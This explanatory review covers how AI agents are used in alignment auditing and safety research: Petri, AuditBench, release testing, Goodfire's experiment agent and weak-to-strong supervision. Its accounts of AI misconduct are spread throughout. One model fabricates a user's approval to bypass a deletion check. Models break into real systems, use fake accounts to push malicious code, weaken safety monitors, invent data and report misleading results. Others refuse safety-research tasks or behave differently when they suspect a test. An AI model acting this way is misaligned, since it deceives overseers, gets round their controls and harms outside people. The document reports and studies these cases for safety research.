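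Anthropic had some independent evidence on what the audit might have missed. It asked employees to spend at least an hour each exploring the two new Claude 4 models, and they filed more than 100 formal reports. None described a major alignment concern that the existing tests had not covered. Anthropic took this as weak assurance about ordinary use. That is reasonable, because an hour of ordinary use would rarely reveal a behavior that appears only in unusual situations.

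Researchers also used a small number of prompts from the agent's conversations to train Opus 4 further, to reduce problems they had seen in early versions. This risked training the model to pass the audit, so they added new seed instructions that tested for the same problems in other ways. They then concluded that the remaining concerns did not amount to a major new risk. The researchers reached this conclusion without the agent, though it had supplied much of the evidence.

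Later audits still required reading the transcripts. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. The scores and summary report from Petri, a later red-teaming agent, exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all three. Petri's notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but it left this evidence out when it summarized thousands of them.

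## 2025 to 2026: auditing agents in benchmarks and in release testing

Anthropic tested its July 2025 agents on a few models with implanted flaws. By late 2026, researchers could compare auditing agents on 56 such models, and Anthropic was using an auditing agent to test every new Claude model.

### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source agent that does much the same job as its earlier red-teaming agent. Anthropic describes it as automating much of the manual work of an alignment test, such as building environments and reading transcripts. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model does when it comes across a crime:

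1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, such as "Let the target discover fraud while it sorts a company's invoices, and see what it does."
2. An auditor model turns this into a scene. It writes the target's system prompt, invents tools such as a file search and an email account, and sends the first message.
3. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. Like the red-teaming agent, it can also prefill answers and rewind the conversation.
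4. A judge model scores the finished transcript on a fixed list of dimensions.
5. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the seeds.

People set the question and the scoring criteria, and the auditor decides how to conduct the conversation. The Decoder reported that Petri brought out deception and whistleblowing in early tests on 14 leading models. People still had to decide whether whistleblowing was a fault. As with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's researchers considered it generally inappropriate for current systems, according to Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits*.

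Petri covers many behaviors, none of them in depth. Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, generates a more thorough evaluation of one behavior chosen by the user, much as the evaluation agent did in July 2025. The third version of Petri includes Bloom and lets users change the auditor and the target's setup separately. An add-on called Dish runs the test with the system prompt and scaffold that the target has in real use. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results don't depend on an AI company. Petri now comes with more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

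### A benchmark of 56 flawed models

The 2025 auditing game had only one flawed model, so a tool might have done well because of how that model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors for AuditBench, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and hard-coding the answers to programming tests. They trained each behavior into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, combining two methods of teaching it with two of hiding it.

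The researchers taught a model a behavior using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained the model to hide the behavior in one of two ways. The first was to provoke the model into confessing, rewrite its answers to remove the confessions, and train it on the rewritten answers. The second also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and it produced models that confessed less.

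The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviors, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 configurations, running each one 16 times on every target, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

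| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri's transcripts with summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

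In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Steering changes the target's activations while it writes, here in a direction associated with honest answers.

The helper uses a second model to write many varied prompts, so the investigator doesn't have to come up with each one itself. The target answers all of them, and the investigator reads the whole batch. For example, one implanted behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which Haiku rarely discovered through chat. When the helper had the target write users' messages, the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. Haiku then posed as people from several AI companies, compared the answers, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another.

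The 58.0% average combines very different success rates across targets. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the four groups are equally large, its average on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. This makes sense, because a model that learned about its flaw from documents can reveal it by writing another such document. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and with the stronger method of hiding, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made the results worse. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group a future model with a real flaw would resemble.

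The scoring is also generous, because in a real audit someone would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right. Anthropic's July 2025 investigator seems to have lost many correct reports at that stage.

### Why useful tools didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves with it, and they give three reasons for the gap.

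Haiku often didn't use a good tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, Haiku never tried the tool. On the document-trained models, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs at finding the behaviors that the helper version reliably exposed. When it could write the start of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway, so the answer revealed nothing new.

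Some tools distracted Haiku from questions it would otherwise have asked. In the Petri configuration, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 standard seeds on each target and gave Haiku the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. Haiku then questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of the runs it used those questions to follow up Petri's themes, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. As a result, it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Petri did help with deference to users who are wrong, a behavior that develops over several messages. Haiku identified it in 41 runs instead of 17. People had written most of the standard seeds to test for high-stakes sabotage, so many of the implanted behaviors had little chance to appear.

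Steering toward honesty misled Haiku in a similar way. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and Haiku spent its time investigating those faults.

Haiku sometimes missed the right explanation even when its evidence was accurate. For a model that hard-codes answers, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems. Haiku responded with general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model was faking solutions. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as the conversation went on, but Haiku called the behavior sycophancy.

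### Better tools or more freedom

The most informative comparison for autonomy is between the same tool with and without a helper. Both versions give access to the same information, but Haiku has to vary the prompts itself when it uses the plain tool, while people have built that step into the version with a helper. The plain tools did not raise the success rate above that of chat alone, while the versions with a helper raised it by 16 to 23 percentage points. Some of this gain comes from extra computation, because tool output didn't count towards the 25,000-token limit and Haiku could read a large batch of answers without using it up. However, Haiku could also have called the plain tools more often but did not.

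The agents also depended on people to make the tools' output usable. Raw readings from inside the target model were too long and noisy for an agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues added several stages of filtering and refined them on 12 of the target models.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger investigator might need less of this help, but AuditBench's main results come from Haiku alone, so they don't measure how much less. Wen and colleagues' agents, which ran on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, did worse when people prescribed the order of their work. This is compatible with the AuditBench result, because the helper there carried out one step thoroughly and Haiku still decided when to call it and what the answers meant.

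### Who does what before a release

Automated audits have grown quickly. The audit of Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025 consisted of 414 conversations. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's methods in April 2026, reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. People wrote all of the scenarios by hand, and a judge model scored the target model on about 30 dimensions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows how the company divided the alignment testing in September:

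| Part of the testing | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral audit | Hold the conversations and score them | Choose what to measure and look for blind spots |
| Review of transcripts | Screen large numbers of them | Read hundreds |
| Training | Flag cheating and lying in samples from the whole run | Investigate the causes and remove faulty tasks |
| Use inside Anthropic | Search the traffic for misconduct | Assess how serious each case is |
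| Written assessment | Review a draft | Write it and respond to the review |

Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 in the behavioral audit, but better than Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify, but less likely to ignore explicit constraints.

Reviewing the draft was an unusually broad task for a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged it accurate but pointed out omissions, including two further incidents from outside testing and some known gaps in the audit. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and said it needed permission from others to describe the two incidents. This kind of review is useful for checking whether a report matches a company's internal records,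 but it can't reveal a flaw that nobody inside the company has noticed.

Using one Claude model to judge another also risks bias. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7.

Outside experts still do some of the release testing. METR (2026) evaluated how well Mythos 5.2, released in November, could do AI research. METR relied on the model's performance on a programming task and on information Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. For the biology tests, Anthropic had expert teams work with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' results without the model would have taken 15 working days, according to an extract in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

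OpenAI similarly uses agents to help monitor its models during internal use. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists, in order, probes of a model's activations, a model that reviews its behavior, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. People respond after these steps.

### What agents found and what they missed

Automated monitoring found some behavior that people would probably have missed. During internal use at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 tried to free up computing power by deleting another job, but a safety check required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please". Anthropic's monitoring found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, so a person reading outputs at random would have to read more than 10,000, on average, to find one.

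An agent's search also turned up more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during cybersecurity tests because a supposed simulation was connected to the internet by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified three such incidents after an agentic search of about 141,000 transcripts. The agents may not have been the first to detect the problem, since the system card credits outside evaluators with catching the publicly disclosed incidents.

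The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two fixed stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fixed procedure took far more work, but it didn't depend on an agent searching the right transcripts.

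Outside testers found problems that Anthropic's behavioral audit had missed. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Another partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has little coverage of very long tasks and situations with several agents.

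People also found an important fault in the training of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's researchers read training transcripts and noticed that some tasks showed a login screen but gave the model no password, and rewarded it for guessing one. They built a test with similar tasks, and every Claude model they tried guessed passwords in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the obstacle. The researchers examined all the computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible.

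Automated checks had not caught this earlier, partly because Anthropic had run them with older models that were too weak to find the loopholes. An auditor weaker than its target will often have this problem. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of the loopholes when given much more computing time and a purpose-built scaffold and prompts. Structure provided by people also partly made up for a weak model in AuditBench.

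### Targets that suspect a test

An audit is meant to show how a model behaves when it isn't being audited. Petri's auditor has to invent the files, the tools and the people, and any inconsistency can reveal to the model that it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

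Anthropic looks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, both inside the model and in its words. An investigator model with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the audited model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the suspicion influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

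These percentages don't show how evaluation awareness changed the model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the size or direction of that effect. The same percentage could come from a model that behaves better because it thinks someone is watching or from one that behaves worse because it thinks the situation isn't real.

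OpenAI has measured part of the effect. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task runs into a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas models that behave well only when observed would be expected to do better in the tests.

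Telling the models what the test measured changed the results significantly, but telling them that they were in a test did not. A correct description of what the test measured moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. For example, an agent that thinks a test is about persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. A realistic setting may therefore not be enough for a valid test if the model misreads the purpose of the task.

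In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model believes it is in a simulation. In simulated versions of AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

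Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they are more aware of being tested. More audits of the same kind couldn't settle the question, because the transcripts would show good behavior in either case.

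## 2025 to 2026: coding agents in the daily work of safety researchers

Petri and similar agents are designed specifically for auditing. Safety researchers also use general coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for everyday tasks such as writing experiment code, repairing data pipelines, replicating published results, drawing plots and watching training runs for problems.

Coding agents' help with daily research is harder to measure than their performance in an audit, because daily research has no planted answer for them to find. The evidence comes from researchers' own accounts and company-wide statistics. Most of those statistics cover AI research in general and may not apply to alignment research, much of which has no automatic score.

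### Goodfire's agent for experiments

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of interpretability research with agents. The models it mentions, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out in 2025, so some of the faults it lists may have become rarer since.

Goodfire distinguishes agents that develop software, which should produce a program that works and lasts, from agents that run experiments, which should finish the experiment and reach a valid conclusion. Most coding agents are better suited to developing software because companies have far more public code to train them on than records of good experiments, more customers want software, and most benchmarks test software development.

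Goodfire therefore built its own agent for experiments, code-named Scribe. Its most important tool is a notebook, a document that runs code in small pieces and keeps the results in memory. If an agent spends five minutes loading a large model and then misspells a variable name, it can rerun only the faulty piece instead of loading the model again, as it would have to with a single script. A notebook also keeps the code, plots and comments together, which makes the work easier for a person to check. Without notebooks, Goodfire's agents left behind a clutter of files with names such as "run_analysis_new.py" and "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py".

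Some of Scribe's tasks came with a method. For one, Goodfire briefly described a way to steer Flux, an image-generation model. Scribe took the difference between the model's activations for smiling and frowning faces, added it while Flux made new images, and laid out the results in one large figure. In another experiment, Scribe looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi and analyzed how redundantly the network stores the digits. These tasks are bounded or close to it, and would have taken a researcher time mainly because of the coding.

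### An open question about a genomics model

Goodfire also gave an early version of Scribe a much vaguer request, to see how it would divide up the problem and how long it would run. Scribe received the *E. coli* genome and example code for loading a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire asked it to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biological concepts.

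Scribe reported several features and plotted where in the genome they were active. One of them, feature 2812, responds to the stretches that code for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that builds proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found this feature and shown it in their preprint on Evo 2.

The rediscovery is a good sign, since human experts had independently thought the feature worth publishing. But people had narrowed the request by choosing the model, the autoencoder and the genome, and by defining an interesting feature as one that matched known biology. An agent can check each feature against the existing map of *E. coli* genes. A feature that matched nothing on the map would be harder to recognize and much harder to verify. The preprint may also have been in the training data of the model behind Scribe, as work on the IOI circuit was in Claude's.

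Broad knowledge helps agents in this kind of search. For example, Evo 2 behaves differently when it processes the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. An agent can recognize these as the three stop codons, which mark where a protein ends, while a machine-learning specialist might think they were random triplets.

### Errors that look like results

An experiment has no equivalent of a software test, so the agent has to decide whether to accept a negative result or try again, and whether a very good result is too good to be true. Goodfire found that its agents usually erred on the side of optimism:

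- They invented data. An agent that couldn't download a dataset drew a figure with the trend it expected to find.
- They presented negative results as positive. For example, an agent might emphasize the one input in a hundred that worked.
- They took bugs for breakthroughs. After a coding error produced 100% accuracy, an agent might accept the figure at face value.

Some of these errors are hard to see in a write-up. In one of Goodfire's examples, an agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that get flagged:

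F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Readers can't judge an F1 score of 0.5 without knowing what share of the test items are correct. If half of them are, a program that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.67, so a score of 0.5 would be worse than flagging everything. If only one item in a hundred is correct, flagging everything scores 0.02, and 0.5 would be much better.

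Goodfire uses other agents to catch such errors. One kind of critic reviews a finished experiment, and another watches the work and steps in when the first agent seems to be taking a shortcut. Researchers can also discuss a session with a different company's model, and GPT-5 found a mistake in Claude Sonnet 4's code this way. MechEvalAgent, a similar critic from Bai and colleagues, missed some of the problems that human experts found, so critics reduce the checking people have to do but don't eliminate it.

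Human checking is the main limit on how many experiments Goodfire can run with agents. The company considers a backlog of unread experiments less harmful than a backlog of unread code. People need an agent's help to change a program that nobody understands, but they can still work on questions related to an experiment that nobody has read. The unread experiments are less harmful only as long as nobody builds on them, because an agent that plans its next five experiments around a bug can waste all five.

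Goodfire sometimes gives several agents the same open question. The agents usually try different approaches, and one useful finding can justify running all of them. When the agents reach the same conclusion, Goodfire counts this as replication, although agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

### Agents with access to the safeguards

Coding agents need broad permissions to be useful, and they sometimes get around restrictions. Goodfire saw agents try to install software from the command line, get blocked, and then find that they could install it through the notebook, where the block didn't apply.

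Two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which cites the company's incident report of October 20. So a coding agent can damage a lab's safety work even if nobody has given it a safety task.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published more figures on delegation than Goodfire has, but they cover AI research in general. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts everyone in OpenAI's research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

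The company sorted its coding agents' output using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

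This suggests that researchers mostly hand over execution, the third of the four decisions in a research project, and still choose the question themselves. The measure exaggerates the difference somewhat because it counts tokens, and a plan that changes the direction of a project may take one paragraph while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI states that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

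The company announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the definitions used here, such a system does long bounded tasks.

Troubleshooting is one of the clearer gains from coding agents. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed for technical reasons. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

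### How often the agents succeed

In November, OpenAI published new success rates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). These are again estimates for AI research in general, and they count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as EconoTimes reports:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

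OpenAI had described its basic method in September. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI used the estimated time a person would have needed as a measure of difficulty, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for the November figures, but any method of this kind favors work with a clear outcome. Much of alignment research consists of questions such as why a model behaves strangely, and a researcher who gets a plausible answer from an agent may have nothing to check it against.

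OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of monitoring tasks and 10% of difficult coding tasks in both March and October (these rates are invented). If monitoring grows from 26% to 72% of the tasks between those months, the average success rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. The real shift in tasks was probably smaller, but it could explain part of the increase. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

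Success depends heavily on the type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring is a good task to delegate because the agent mostly has to notice when something looks abnormal.

According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. The earlier figures for successful tasks therefore include many that the agent would not have finished alone.

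In the November figures, contributions to OpenAI's "Safety & Alignment" work, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. The figure shows where people directed their effort, not how much agents contributed. OpenAI connects the increase to new hires, to staff who moved into safety work, and to the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

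Spending on agents has grown even faster. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Some of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

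Success rates for single tasks don't show whether research as a whole goes faster, since a project can get stuck at a step that agents don't help with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the overall effect. It too concerns AI research in general, with a focus on how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

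The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

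Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, a company that doubled its pace would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

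Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms the evidence it could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He suspects that the published benchmark figures are only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

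The pace of model improvement can double without alignment research going twice as fast. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which agents do best. If alignment research has fewer such tasks, AI will speed it up less, and models will improve faster than the methods for making them safe.

### Lines of code and staff surveys

Other estimates of the speed-up are based on what employees produce or report. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what this implies for research, since coding is only part of it. In all of Kwa's economic models, coding agents more than double a researcher's output if the code is as good per line as before and no longer than necessary. That condition is hard to meet because agents can easily write more code than a task requires.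 Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Surveys are easier to conduct but harder to trust. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of how staff used the company's models, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a later survey, asking exactly what the question was and how long employees spent on their answers.

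Grading finished work avoids some of these problems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held it to the standard Epoch expects of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. To meet that standard, someone would still have to find and supply what the models' work lacked. Epoch studies trends in AI, so these tasks are not alignment research.

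### Models that refuse safety research

A coding agent can also decline to help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the type of activity, the model's degree of autonomy, and whether the work threatened to replace the model.

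The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to work on safety-related tasks. The models cited concerns about the direction of the research, its scope, and their involvement in training themselves.

Refusals like these are probably hard to avoid entirely, because a request to implant a flaw in a model for an auditing test looks harmful out of context. A refusal is at least visible, so the researcher can explain the purpose or use another model. A refusal causes more trouble when an agent is supposed to work unattended overnight.

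Later Claude models do at least some safety research. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days on the alignment problem of training a strong model with a weak teacher. But the experiment didn't measure how often the model refuses, and this problem is less likely to look harmful than many of the tasks safety researchers need done.

### Are special tools worth building?

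Some safety researchers want to build tools that make agents better at safety research in particular. In 2025, coding agents made larger mistakes with specialized interpretability software than with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, presumably because their training data contained much less of the specialized code. One proposed remedy was to have an agent write a guide to each software package based on its own mistakes, so that the next agent wouldn't repeat them.

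The main objection is that better models soon make such tools unnecessary. Critics cite the postmortem of Coordinal, an organization that worked on automating safety research. On this view, a team that spends six months on a guide for one generation of models may finish it just as the next generation stops needing it. By the same reasoning, safety researchers should postpone projects that are mostly engineering and first do the ones that depend on human judgment. Goodfire partly agrees. It expects many of its agents' faults to disappear as models improve, and advises against building too much specifically for agents, since they work best with the clear code and good documentation that people need anyway.

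How fast a tool becomes obsolete probably depends on its purpose. A guide supplies knowledge that the model lacks, but the next model may already have it. A sandbox that prevents an agent from editing the code that scores its work will probably stay useful for longer. Agents sometimes change that code without meaning to cheat, for example to fix an error message, and end up with a score that is too high. A more capable agent might make this mistake less often, but the researcher would still need to know that the score was genuine.

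Supporters of human-guided agents draw a similar distinction. When the goal is fixed, a person can wait for the result and check it. Exploratory research has no such endpoint, and an early choice can affect everything after it. For example, an agent might consider three explanations for a model's strange behavior, drop the right one because of a bug, and deliver a careful report on the other two a week later. A reviewer who sees only the report may never learn that the agent considered a third. Supporters therefore want tools that show which paths the agents considered and abandoned, so that a researcher can step in at the decisions that matter. They argue that this will become more urgent as one person supervises more agents, because some researchers already struggle to keep track of a handful.

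Skeptics reply that agents with good judgment won't need this much guidance, and that good research often comes from leaving the original goal for a more important one. Supporters answer that nobody would leave even an excellent human researcher unsupervised for months. OpenAI's data partly support them, since long tasks often still needed a person to intervene. The data don't show whether special interfaces would improve those interventions, and supporters propose user studies to find out.

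## April 2026: Claude agents work on weak-to-strong supervision

In daily research, people still choose most of the methods that coding agents carry out. In April 2026, however, Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a score to raise and let them choose their own methods. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model well when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes many mistakes.

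### Why a weak model stands in for people

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model much smarter than people wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could rate it reliably. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to study this problem before such a model exists. A small model stands in for the people, and a larger model for the future AI. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this OpenAI study and the April 2026 study.

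The strong model could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead outperform its teacher, because a large model has already learned a lot from pretraining, its first and longest training on ordinary text. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked for. The teacher then only has to bring out what the strong model already knows.

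Burns and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the analogy. A future model will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, so it could learn to reproduce human mistakes instead of giving correct answers. Current models may be much worse at predicting a small model's errors, so the experiment could make this failure look rarer than it will be. Pretraining text also contains plenty of human-level work but would not contain superhuman work in the same way, so correct answers may be unusually easy to elicit in the experiment.

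### Performance gap recovered

The score that the agents had to raise is called performance gap recovered (PGR). It compares three accuracies on the same test:

- the weak accuracy, which the small teacher reaches after training on correct labels
- the weak-to-strong accuracy, which the strong model reaches with only the teacher's labels to learn from
- the ceiling, which the strong model reaches after training on correct labels

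PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose the teacher gets 62% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 82% (both numbers are invented). A strong model that gets 67% right after learning from the teacher has a PGR of (67 − 62) / (82 − 62) = 0.25. At 82% it would score 1, and at 60% it would score −0.1 because it did worse than its teacher. The score is more sensitive when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. One extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and 0.2 when it is 5 points.

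Calculating the ceiling requires correct labels, so researchers can measure PGR only on questions that people can already answer. They can use PGR to develop a method, but they then have to trust the method on questions where they can't measure PGR.

In 2023, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by also training GPT-4 to make confident predictions. Recovery was much poorer in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents in the 2026 study worked on a version of that task.

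### Nine agents and a remote scorer

Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. There is a clear gap between the two, and a training run takes less than two hours. For each test question, the student sees two replies to a user and predicts which is better. Some questions came from the same collections as the training data, and others from two separate benchmarks.

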